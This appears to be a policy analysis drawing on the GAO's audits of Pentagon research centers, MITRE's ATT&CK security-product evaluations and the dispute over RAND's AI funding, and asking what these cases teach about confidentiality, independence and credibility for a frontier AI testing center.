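Later investigations found financial faults at Aerospace. The House Armed Services Committee's *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control* (1965) concerned its finances. *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that Aerospace and MITRE had spent contract fees on entertainment and on company officers' personal expenses. That was a poor use of public money, but it is not evidence that Aerospace leaked a contractor's design or gave biased advice. The GAO did raise a question about objectivity at the Pentagon's FFRDCs in general, because their trustees had broad ties to private industry and the Defense Department left each sponsor to design its own controls, some of which were more rigorous than others.

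### How the designs reached the reviewer

Contractors risked less by being candid with Aerospace about their designs because it had no product of its own to improve. The Air Force, which needed the missile to work, got advice from Aerospace staff who had seen all the parts.

Aerospace had no contract with the contractors, so the Air Force required them to cooperate through what it called "enabling clauses" in its own contracts with each company. Jensen quotes one that obliged the contractor to attend meetings, answer Aerospace's requests for technical information, discuss the program with Aerospace's employees and accept its technical direction. If a direction changed the contract, the Air Force and Aerospace issued it as a numbered directive. This protected the contractor from the risk of doing extra work that the government would not pay for.

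Even under compulsion, aerospace companies did not disclose everything. According to Jensen, they hid their unpatented methods from competitors and sometimes from the government, because they feared an agency would use the information to invite bids from their rivals. The Aerospace Corporation therefore promised to guard a contractor's private data as a prudent company would guard its own. Contractors that wanted more protection could negotiate special agreements for particular data. The corporation also required employees in sensitive positions to disclose their outside interests periodically to top management. It enforced its conflict-of-interest rules through their employment contracts, even after they left.

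Aerospace's promise of secrecy had one large exception, as it would hand over the data if the government required it. A missile contractor could probably accept that, because the government was paying for its work. A frontier developer that paid for its own model and feared government interference would have more reason to object.

### How well the precedent fits AI

An American company that built intercontinental missiles had in practice one customer, so if it refused to deal with Aerospace, it could expect to lose its only sale. A frontier AI developer has millions of customers, and under voluntary testing it can refuse a tester and keep selling. Aerospace needed contractors' confidence to get full and frank answers, but an AI testing center would need developers' confidence to get any information at all. It would therefore have to convince them that it was independent and secure.

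An agency could copy the enabling clause into its contracts for AI services and require the supplier to cooperate with an FFRDC. This seems worth trying, but it would cover only developers that wanted the contract, and perhaps only the models the agency was buying. A developer with plenty of private business could turn down the sale. Because developers can refuse, they can also bargain over terms that missile contractors more or less had to accept, including what the government may see.

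An AI tester would also have to handle information differently from Aerospace. The Air Force hired Aerospace partly to carry information between contractors, so that the parts of a missile would fit together. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted it as a benefit that an adviser overseeing several missiles could recommend replacing a weak subsystem in one with a better one from another. An AI tester that did the equivalent would be passing know-how between rivals, even if this made the second developer's models safer. The tester would therefore need internal barriers to keep its clients' information separate, which would have defeated much of Aerospace's purpose.

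The largest difference is that stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen rocket designs. A company that obtained the drawings for a rival's rocket engine still needed factories, test stands and skilled workers to build it. An American company also had to sell the engine to the Air Force, whose advisers had probably seen the original. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on rented computers, and may be more interested in using it for cyberattacks than in selling it.

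A ban on competing is a good answer to the contractors' fear that the reviewer would become a rival. It should work about as well for training methods, which are useful mainly to rivals. It does very little to protect weights, because a thief could copy them from a center's badly protected server even if the center had no shareholders, no products and no plans to sell anything.

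## The Pentagon's data-access pilot: how FFRDCs handled contractors' secrets

The most direct evidence on how FFRDCs treat companies' secrets comes from a pilot program that the Department of Defense started in December 2017. It let the department's FFRDCs read contractors' proprietary data without first asking each company. Proprietary data is information that a company owns and keeps confidential because rivals could profit from it. In exchange for this access, the centers and their researchers accepted extra rules. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a March 2020 GAO report, examined how well they followed those rules.

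### Asking every company

The acquisition regulation gives FFRDCs special access to suppliers' data, but Pentagon officials must also obey the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without permission. An official who had a missile maker's cost figures could not simply give them to RAND. Before the pilot, the department generally had FFRDC researchers sign nondisclosure agreements with the companies that owned the data.

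This worked well enough when a project involved only a few companies. Lincoln Laboratory, which tends to work on one program or technology at a time, told the auditors that it had a blanket nondisclosure agreement with its sponsor and signed narrower ones with individual companies as needed. The Aerospace Corporation had a blanket agreement with the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, which also required its prime contractors to share information with Aerospace directly. That requirement closely resembles the enabling clauses of the 1960s.

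Asking each contractor for permission worked badly for large databases. The Cost Assessment Data Enterprise, a web application that holds cost, software and technical reports on major weapons programs, contains data from hundreds of contractors. For a 2017 study, the Software Engineering Institute sent roughly 100 requests for permission to use contractors' software data. It got no replies and finished its report without the updated data. A representative of the institute pointed out that contractors have no incentive to answer such a request. Answering would also have taken them time, so their silence doesn't show that they distrusted the institute.

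The Trade Secrets Act would also matter in AI testing. As federal employees, CAISI's officials would presumably need a developer's permission before passing its internal test records to an FFRDC. That requirement would protect the developer better than anything in the FFRDC rules does.

### What Congress allowed

In 2016 the Defense Department asked Congress for authority to share contractors' data with its FFRDCs. Section 235 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017 created a three-year pilot that let Pentagon personnel disclose such data to the centers, but only so the centers could provide administrative, technical or professional services to the department. The authority covered information belonging to the department's other contractors, but not to companies without a Pentagon contract.

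The act required a center and its researchers to accept the ethics rules that apply to government personnel, including the Trade Secrets Act, and barred them from disclosing or using a trade secret without specific authorization. In guidance dated December 21, 2017, the Pentagon expanded these conditions into eight protections and told sponsors to add them to each center's sponsoring agreement.

Two of the eight allowed a center to use the data only for purposes covered by its contract, and not to compete against a third party or for any other current or future research or technology development. The ban on other research goes well beyond the FAR, which only restricts competition. Under a similar term, an AI tester that learned how a developer filtered its training data could not use the method in its own later research, even if it planned to give the results away.

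Most of the remaining requirements concerned individual researchers. Each had to sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to the pilot, and the center had to train its staff to handle proprietary information. The center also had to run a financial disclosure program comparable to the government's, so that nobody worked on a matter in which they had a financial interest. Every year the parent organization had to certify that it had reviewed and archived the disclosure forms. If a bidder contacted a researcher about a job while the researcher was helping the Pentagon choose between bidders, the researcher had to tell the contracting officer and withdraw from the selection until they had unconditionally rejected the approach.

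Under the last protection, the parent had to notify the contracting officer, the center's sponsor and the official in charge of the department's FFRDCs of any disclosure that violated the Trade Secrets Act, but it did not have to notify the company that owned the secret.

Before the pilot, a contractor could refuse to share its data with an FFRDC's researchers, or sign an agreement with them that it might later enforce in court. The pilot let officials share the data without asking the contractor, which had to rely on promises the FFRDC had made to the government.

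### What the centers did with the data

Six of the department's ten FFRDCs joined the pilot, and by September 2019 they had enrolled 33 of their projects, or about 1.5%. RAND's National Defense Research Institute had 18 of the 33. Researchers had completed 11 projects and were working on another 10, and one was on hold. The other 11 had left the pilot because the researchers found they did not need the data or could get them directly from the owner. AI evaluators might likewise ask developers for more data than they need.

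The auditors examined six projects in detail, four of which were complete. They chose at least one from each center that had enrolled a project by December 2018, and they favored completed projects.

Two of these studied whether American industry could make enough munitions. For one, the Systems and Analyses Center, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, combined data on parts and production levels at many suppliers with broader figures on employment and output. The center's representatives said getting a separate agreement with every company would have been essentially impossible. A Pentagon official said the analysis let her office meet a reporting requirement that the department lacked the staff to handle itself.

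A third project supported a study of how the Pentagon buys software. The Software Engineering Institute worked on it with one of MITRE's centers, and this time the institute got the data. The researchers found large gaps in what the department had collected.

The fourth study, by RAND's Project Air Force, looked for early signs that a contractor would perform badly. The Air Force thought the results promising enough to fund a second project. Of the pilot's studies, the fourth is the closest to AI testing, because the companies' own records could count against them. A contractor with a poor record would have had good reason to ignore a request for permission, so a study limited to willing companies might have missed the contractors that mattered most.

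Even with legal permission, researchers could not always get access to the data. Project Air Force researchers could not get into some databases because they had no military or government email address. Guidance for another database, owned by the General Services Administration, prohibited showing its contractor evaluations to any contractor or nongovernment body. Updating the sponsoring agreements took between a few weeks and seven months, during which the centers could not proceed with some planned analyses.

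### Which protections were missing

All six participating centers had updated their agreements, which included most of the protections. But none of the agreements contained the instruction about job offers from bidders, and each left out one of the three officials whom the parent had to notify of a leak. The templates that the Pentagon had given to sponsors also lacked the job-offer instruction and omitted the sponsor from the list of officials, so the department was at least partly at fault. The office that managed the pilot did not know about the omissions until the auditors raised them.

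The agreements required annual certification, but the centers mostly neglected it. Only two parent organizations gave the auditors a certificate, one during the audit and the other after its sponsor had received a draft of the audit report. Representatives for the other four centers said they generally reviewed researchers' financial disclosures as part of their ordinary conflict-of-interest programs, and they may well have done so. A missing certificate is a much smaller failing than a missing review, but the managing office had not collected or checked the certificates and did not know any were missing until the auditors told it.

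For 11 of the 33 projects, the managing office had also not received the initial description of the work and the data it required. In five of these cases, the center had sent the description to its Air Force or Army sponsor, which had not forwarded it. An Air Force official said the managing office had asked him only for the quarterly reports.

### What six projects can show

The GAO describes its sample as nongeneralizable, so readers can't use it to estimate how often projects succeeded across the pilot, let alone how well FFRDCs protect secrets in general. The auditors also favored completed projects, which made them more likely to hear about successes. The accounts of the benefits came from the researchers who had wanted the data and the officials who had wanted the studies.

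One munitions study went ahead without hundreds of separate agreements, which is enough to show that the pilot could do what Congress intended. The case against the department's oversight is stronger because it doesn't rely on a sample. The auditors checked the agreements and certifications of all six participating centers and the reports on all 33 projects.

The audit did not test whether anyone had leaked or misused a secret. The auditors interviewed Pentagon officials, database managers and representatives of all ten centers, but their description of their methods mentions no interviews with the companies whose data the centers had seen. This is an unfortunate gap, because a company is better placed than the center or its sponsor to notice that a rival suddenly knows its costs.

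### After the audit

The GAO made six recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. In two, the GAO asked the Pentagon to put the missing details into the agreements and to make sure the centers and sponsors followed the protections. The other four were about managing the pilot: collecting complete information on projects, planning an evaluation, identifying lessons, and consulting the people involved.

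The Pentagon then carried out the four recommendations about management but neither of the two about protecting data, according to the GAO's online record for *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In May 2020 the managing office said it would require sponsors to document that the protections were in their agreements. It had not done so by the time the pilot ended, and the GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented" because correcting the agreements no longer had any benefit. The office also asked sponsors to confirm that the protections had been followed, for instance that all the disclosure forms were on file, but it could not show the GAO that they had answered.

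The office did show that it had asked the centers and sponsors about violations, and that they had reported none. This is mildly encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if someone other than the centers and their sponsors had looked for violations, because copying a file leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed. Even if every leak had been detected, finding none in the 21 projects that were complete or under way in September 2019 would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with leaks in one project out of eight. A company might accept that risk for old cost reports, but probably not for the weights of its best model.

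The pilot's authority was due to expire on December 21, 2020, unless Congress extended it or made it permanent. Officials and researchers had told GAO auditors that they still needed the data. The GAO's record describes the pilot as ended and mentions no extension or permanent version. Unless a later law restored the authority, Pentagon officials again need the owners' permission.

### Employees' private interests

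Even when an FFRDC has no conflict of interest as an organization, one of its researchers may own shares in the company under review. GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) compared how four departments handled such personal conflicts. It sampled eight centers, and its findings can't be generalized to all FFRDCs.

The Department of Defense had the most detailed policy, which it had updated in January 2007 after the president of one of its FFRDCs resigned over a perceived conflict of interest. The policy required the centers to regulate gifts, outside activities and financial interests. It also required annual financial statements from everyone who could materially influence a finding that might affect outside interests. The Department of Energy required its contractors to deal with outside employment that might create a conflict, and its nuclear weapons agency was planning to require disclosure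 of all personal conflicts.

The Departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services had general policies that did not specify what a center had to cover. Homeland Security had given its contractors some guidance on conflicts with the department's interests. But at both departments, under the contractors' own rules, employees were to avoid or disclose activities that might conflict with their employer's interests. At the cancer laboratory that Health and Human Services sponsors, the contractor required about 20% of employees to report such activities and let most of the others decide whether they had anything to report.

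A rule that protects the employer is a poor safeguard for AI testing. If a university ran a testing center and received large donations from an AI developer, both the university and a researcher who owned shares in the developer would gain from a favorable report. The researcher would have no obvious conflict with the university, but would have one with the public, which the rule did not mention.

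Both departments agreed to review their policies, and GAO has closed its recommendations as implemented. Homeland Security revised its directive on FFRDCs, and Health and Human Services issued a final rule in August 2011. All four departments met in December 2012 to compare their practices and agreed to meet every year. The Pentagon also acted on a recommendation in GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) that defense contractors' employees face safeguards against personal conflicts of interest similar to those for federal employees.

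The rules are probably better than they were in 2008, but an agency can satisfy this kind of recommendation by issuing a rule, and the pilot shows that much can still go wrong afterwards. The Pentagon had the most detailed policy of the four departments compared in 2008, yet a decade later the office managing the pilot did not notice that annual certifications were missing. The Commerce Department was not part of the comparison, and a testing center under NIST could not rely on the other departments' policies.

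Such a center would need unusually strict rules, because many people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer or might like to. Some may still hold shares from an earlier job. The pilot's rule on job offers would be a useful starting point, but it applied only to researchers helping to choose between bidders. An AI center would have to extend it to anyone testing a developer's model.

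### What the Pentagon can see

The Pentagon's research office oversees all ten of the department's FFRDCs, while individual sponsors, such as the Air Force, manage them. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) concluded that the office was guaranteed only the comprehensive reviews, which may be five years apart. It depended on the sponsors' willingness to share the performance information they collect every year. Officials said they had obtained technical results each year but had met resistance when they asked for more, such as spending data for individual projects.

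The GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to provide the information annually. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in June 2025, almost three years later, while the revised policy was under review. The audit covered the centers' effectiveness, not their handling of secrets. But the research office had also managed the data-access pilot since July 2018, and had depended on sponsors to send it records for that too.

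This matters because a sponsor is not very suspicious of the center it oversees. It chose the center, uses its work and would have to replace it if the relationship failed. A more distant office has less reason to overlook problems, but it needs the records to find them.

### Checking before access

Nobody at the Pentagon was clearly responsible for verifying the pilot's protections, so people checked some of them on their own initiative and left others unchecked. In two of the six sampled projects, an official at the sponsor collected the researchers' nondisclosure agreements and financial certifications. In another, the official who had requested the study confirmed that the researchers were part of the pilot and told the database's manager that he could share the data. In the remaining three, before granting access, database staff confirmed that the center had updated its agreement and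 that the researchers had the individual protections in place.

The database staff had the best arrangement, because they could withhold the data until the paperwork was in order. Even so, they confirmed that each agreement had an addendum but missed that the addendum itself was incomplete.

A frontier developer could do the same check more thoroughly. The munitions suppliers could no longer withhold their data, which were already in government databases. Under voluntary testing, a developer still holds its own model and records, so it could insist on reading the sponsoring agreement and each tester's nondisclosure agreement before granting access.

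That would not help with duties that arise later, such as the yearly review of financial disclosures or the withdrawal of a tester who has received a job offer. For those, a developer would need the agreement to name someone outside the center who must inspect the records and report any failure to the developer.

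## MITRE's tests of commercial security products

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs six FFRDCs, has published findings about companies' products since about 2018, which the FFRDC researchers who read companies' secrets in the Pentagon's pilot were not asked to do. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff break into a practice network the way a known hacking group would and record what commercial security products detect. Poireault (2026) writes in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the industry long considered these tests the gold standard. They have since lost most of their participants, including some of the largest vendors.

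The tests are mainly relevant to whether the public can believe a tester. They are weak evidence about whether a tester can keep secrets, because a vendor only has to supply a working product that it already sells. An intrusion into one of MITRE's own networks is more relevant to secrecy.

### How a round works

ATT&CK is a public catalog of the tactics and techniques that real attackers use. The main series of tests, called Enterprise, covers endpoint detection and response products, which watch an organization's computers for intruders and alert its security staff.

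Each round imitates one or more real groups of attackers. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's own account of the program, describes how staff prepare. Analysts survey current threats, study malware samples and choose the groups, with ordinary users of the products in mind. They then break each group's methods into steps and rebuild them as a realistic intrusion. Other staff write the attack tools and build the victim network, and a third team works out what a good product should detect. In 2025 MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that abuses stolen identities and cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

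The vendor installs its product in MITRE's network, and MITRE runs the attack. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, the staff then process the results, receive feedback and publish. The overview mentions no vendor veto, which makes these terms better for the public than those METR accepted from OpenAI in June 2026.

Vendors learn a good deal about the test in advance. Before vendors signed up for an earlier round, MITRE Engenuity's invitation, *ATT&CK Evaluations*, named the two groups that MITRE would imitate. Vendors also receive a document that lists the techniques in scope, but they do not know which of those MITRE will choose, Lex Crumpton, the program's technical lead, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*. Vendors may change their products' settings during the test, and MITRE marks the results that depended on a change.

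*EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, therefore calls the evaluation an open-book test. If a product catches an attack only after the vendor has adjusted it, the result shows that the vendor can prepare for an attack it knows about. A customer whose staff cannot make the same adjustment learns little about the product as sold. The article quotes a marketing manager at the vendor Exabeam on "MITRE Mode", a configuration nobody would use in real operations.

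Tests of an AI model's safeguards could go wrong in the same way. If a developer knew months ahead which attack methods the tester would try, it could block those and leave the model vulnerable to similar ones.

### What MITRE publishes

MITRE publicly reports what each product detected at each step of the attack, but gives no scores, rankings or ratings. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the evaluation is a collaboration with each vendor, not a competition, and that vendors approach detection in different ways. MITRE's announcement of the 2024 results also notes that organizations have different needs. A company with two security analysts might reasonably prefer a product that misses a few steps to one that produces more alerts than they can review.

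In 2020 MITRE added a tool for comparing vendors side by side. It also released a do-it-yourself version of that year's test, which let users run the attack against products in their own networks. The do-it-yourself version is probably the program's best feature, because a skeptical buyer with the right skills does not have to trust MITRE.

An AI tester could copy this only in part. MITRE bases its scenarios on public reports of attacks, so publishing them tells criminals little they could not already find. An AI tester could not safely publish a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Developers could also train their models on any test questions the tester published. The public would have to take more of an AI tester's work on trust, so its independence would matter more.

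Because MITRE refused to rank products, vendors calculated their own scores. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) describes how Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in 2023, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. IT-Administrator explains that a single step in the 2021 round could produce several detections, so a vendor that divided detections by steps could exceed 100%.

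The research firm Forrester responded to the 2024 results with *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, which noted that some of the techniques in the test, such as opening a command shell, can be harmless. A product that raises an alert every time will score well but be exhausting to use. One participant in that round produced more than a million alerts over three scenarios, according to Forrester's figures in IT-Administrator.

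The results of the 2025 round depended heavily on the method of counting. Techzine put the average result at almost 100%. IT-Administrator counted only the two most informative kinds of alert, and only those that needed no change of settings. By that count, three of the eleven products caught 89 or 90 of the 90 steps with no false alarms, but the median product caught 33 and the weakest caught 10. A buyer who saw only the vendors' advertisements would not have known that the products differed so much.

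MITRE presumably avoided rankings to stay neutral, but this let the tested companies interpret the test. An FFRDC that published only raw results on AI models would invite developers to do the same. It would do better to state its own conclusion plainly, along with the main reasons for doubting it, and to agree with developers beforehand on how they may quote it.

### Who pays, and which part of MITRE does the work

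Vendors paid for the 2020 round, according to MITRE's announcement, and for the 2022 round, according to MITRE Engenuity. Poireault describes the Enterprise test as backed by the Department of Defense, which may mean the department supports the wider program.

Vendors' fees are tiny compared with MITRE's other income. MITRE's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $2.3 million of revenue from services out of a total of $2.48 billion. Even if the fees made up all of the service revenue, they were less than 0.1% of the total. They might still matter to the evaluation team, since it has only 12 to 15 people. But there is little sign that the fees led MITRE to treat vendors gently. William Booth, the program's general manager, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors in the 2024 round had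 higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

MITRE ran the early rounds of the evaluations under its own name. It then set up a separate nonprofit, MITRE Engenuity, whose *Form 990* for its first year lists the evaluations among its programs. Impala's nonprofit database entry, *MITRE ENGENUITY INCORPORATED*, shows that Engenuity filed its last return in 2021. MITRE's return for 2023 lists Engenuity as one of MITRE's own programs, with expenses of $9.8 million and revenue of $1.7 million.

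MITRE still called Engenuity a subsidiary in its press releases. Both descriptions could be correct, because tax law can treat a wholly owned company as part of its owner, and MITRE reported owning at least one such company. The 2024 return lists the revenue from services under a different program, MITRE Labs. Charles Clancy, who speaks for the evaluations, heads MITRE Labs, so the tests may have moved there.

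In either case, the FFRDC rules do not appear to bind the part of MITRE that runs the tests. The tax returns place the six FFRDCs in two other divisions, MITRE National Security and MITRE Public Sector, and the acquisition regulation exempts a parent organization's other business from the ban on competing. IT-Administrator writes that MITRE may not sell products or compete with industry because it operates FFRDCs. The regulation is narrower than that, although MITRE's agreements with its sponsors or its own policies may be stricter.

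MITRE still has a strong reason to behave as if the rules applied. The two divisions that contain the FFRDCs spent about $2.06 billion in 2024, and a scandal over rigged product tests could put some of that work at risk. Like the Aerospace Corporation, MITRE also has no product that competes with the ones it examines. The evaluations show that an FFRDC's parent organization can be a credible tester without the FFRDC rules. But a frontier developer would have to check which part of MITRE it was dealing with, because a contract with MITRE Labs would include an FFRDC's obligations only if someone wrote them in. The staff may also overlap, since MITRE Labs supplies experts and research platforms to all six FFRDCs.

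### Why vendors left

Participation held at about 30 vendors for three rounds and then fell sharply.

| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| First round | APT3 | 12 |
| 2020 | APT29 | 21 |
| 2021 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 |
| 2023 | Turla | 29 to 31 |
| 2024 | North Korean hackers, CL0P and LockBit | 19 |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 |

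The vendor counts through 2021 come from MITRE and MITRE Engenuity. For the APT29 round, MITRE's original release gives 21 vendors, but Engenuity's 2022 announcement gives 12. For 2023, Techzine counts 29 vendors and Poireault counts 30, while IT-Administrator reports that 31 signed up.

Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round that June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the company wanted to focus its resources on its Secure Future Initiative and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks also cited the demands on their engineers. None of them openly criticized the test, though SentinelOne's comment that "Done right, nothing has come close" was slightly pointed praise.

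Clancy gave MITRE's side in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that participating took vendors a lot of time. MITRE tries to make each test harder than the last, and he conceded that it may have gone too far that year. He also acknowledged that MITRE's annual forum for planning the test with vendors had lapsed.

Others in the industry blamed the publicity. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike who used to work at Microsoft, called the tests "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily to win good press without improving security much. He also suggested that budget cuts at MITRE had given some vendors a chance to step back. He was critical even though his own employer took part in 2025.

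Poor results may have led some vendors to leave, but they cannot explain every case. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than half of what they should have, and it thinks the weaker ones then dropped out. MITRE's participant lists show that 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 did not take part in 2025, while three others joined. But one of the 11 was Palo Alto Networks, which had claimed 100% detection in each of the previous two rounds. A company with a perfect score has little to gain from another test and could easily do worse.

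Participation fell in both 2024 and 2025 as MITRE made the test harder, which raises doubts about whether a voluntary test can also be demanding. MITRE began to measure false alarms in 2024 and added cloud systems in 2025. Both changes made the test more realistic, though the 2024 version had faults. In one example from Techzine, a product that missed an early step could also lose credit for a later one. The numbers don't prove that the harder tests caused the decline, but Clancy evidently thought they had contributed.

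Three vendors that the research firm Gartner ranks among the market's leaders were absent from the 2025 results. Buyers lost the most, because they could not use the results to compare those vendors' products with the rest. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than computer security, so if two or three refused a test, the public might learn nothing from it about the most capable models.

### What happened in 2026

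In February MITRE set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK program, with members from government, industry and academia. MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026) lists methodology, transparency and the program's sustainability among the subjects they advise on. MITRE had also promised to revive the vendor forum for the 2026 round. Consulting vendors is sensible because they can tell MITRE when a scenario is unrealistic, but it also gives companies that are free to withdraw a say in how hard the test will be. Techzine expected MITRE to be more cautious about complexity in future.

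Some vendors still take part in the program. Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors its customers' networks for attacks, announced in May that it would join that year's evaluations and promised not to adjust its product for the scenario. The announcement also advertised that the company had detected 100% of attack steps in 2024, and it included MITRE's standard notice that MITRE endorses no vendor.

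In September, the British testing company SE Labs announced a rival program called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined, and all had taken part in MITRE's tests. SE Labs began testing in July and expects to publish in January 2027. It will let analysts at Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication. Clancy told Poireault that MITRE welcomed vendors' continued investment in independent testing.

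PIVOT will also publish rankings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026), so MITRE's policy of not ranking vendors probably wasn't what had kept them in its tests. Palo Alto Networks had no engineers to spare for MITRE in 2025 but found time for another demanding test a year later. Its priorities may have changed, but it may also have preferred a different tester. Frontier AI developers can also choose among outside evaluators, and could favor whichever offers the easiest terms.

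An FFRDC with a federal budget would not need fees from the companies it tested, but the experience of the ATT&CK Evaluations suggests that needing those companies' products is the larger problem. MITRE could easily have done without the fees, but it needed the products to run a useful comparison.

### MITRE's AI lab

In 2024, MITRE also opened a laboratory for testing AI, the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia. According to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, the lab is meant to help federal agencies assess systems that use AI. Its methods include simulated environments, attempts to make a system fail, and experiments with human users. Under the process MITRE designed for these assessments, the amount of scrutiny depends on how the agency will use the system, because a fault in air traffic control would matter much more than a bad film recommendation.

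In one example of that process, MITRE had worked with the Federal Aviation Administration on how a safety standard for aircraft software might change to cover machine learning. FedScoop's account of the launch does not name any frontier developer's model that the lab had tested. The lab may have tested one since, but that was not its job when it opened. An agency can often find out whether a system is safe for a particular use without seeing the developer's training methods or a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

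## RAND: outside funding and the limits of the rules

RAND runs four FFRDCs but does much of its AI work outside them, with money from philanthropists. In 2023, journalists and members of Congress began to ask whether that money and related personal ties had influenced federal policy on AI. The dispute matters for AI testing because RAND now evaluates frontier models.

### The gifts

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. RAND's president and chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the money at his discretion, and he chose a training program in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging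 Technology Initiatives* describes a second gift of $10.5 million that October. Critics usually cite the year's total, $16 million.

The gifts continued after the dispute began. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a gift of $2.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million in August 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. The five gifts total $27 million, all to be allocated by Matheny.

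Open Philanthropy was not paying for a particular study, which counts in RAND's favor. But its gifts depended heavily on its opinion of one man, Matheny. It said it was impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, including in the White House. It also classed its support under potential risks from advanced AI, so anyone at RAND who hoped for another gift knew what the donor cared about.

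### RAND's part in the executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4 required NIST to develop safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

RAND and its critics agree that RAND helped with the order but disagree about how much. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected the evidence in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had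 supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. The two accounts give very different impressions of RAND's role, but both could be true, since a recommendation can take the form of a draft clause.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security center, had made in Senate testimony on September 19. This shows that RAND's ideas prevailed, but not that RAND wrote the text, since the White House could have taken the recommendations from the testimony or reached them independently. The testimony also helps RAND's case somewhat, because Alstott argued for these measures in public six weeks before the order.

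The critics complained mainly about who would gain from the order. Cruz argued that it would "protect powerful and established AI companies" and listed RAND's ties to them. Matheny was a trustee of a body that oversees Anthropic. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND, and Matheny was on its board. None of these ties is improper in itself, but together they suggest that a small group of like-minded people was paying for the research, helping to write the policy and supplying staff to the offices that would carry it out.

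Some of Cruz's details were wrong or weak. Matheny had left the Anthropic post nine months earlier. McCauley was one of the directors who had voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, so she was unlikely to convey the company's wishes. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but there was a financial link, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

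It is also doubtful that the order favored the large developers, since its reporting duties fell mainly on them. Cruz could reply that a large company can afford the paperwork and a small rival cannot, but that argument concerns the policy's effects, and RAND's researchers could have supported the policy for honest reasons. Even the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which is critical of these networks, cautions that Matheny's ties to a think tank while he was in government do not mean its donors dictated his opinions, and the same caution applies to his time at RAND.

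### The House letter

Members of the House Science Committee had raised a narrower concern on December 14, 2023, about the outside research that NIST planned to fund through its new AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. The group, which included Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, asked how the institute would award the money and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

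DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked the letter to worries that research from groups like RAND might shape NIST's work. DailyAI is a minor outlet, and the letter requested information rather than finding favoritism. Still, it is harder to dismiss as partisan than Cruz's letter, which opens by accusing the Biden administration of censorship. An agency that chose an FFRDC to test AI models should expect similar questions, especially since the law would let it award the contract without competition.

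### A seat on Anthropic's Trust

Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, rising to a majority within four years. The company must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Matheny, after a year-long search, and the company announced them in September 2023.

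Matheny was therefore a trustee for at least the last six weeks before Biden signed the order. He left in December 2023 to preempt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to the statement in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

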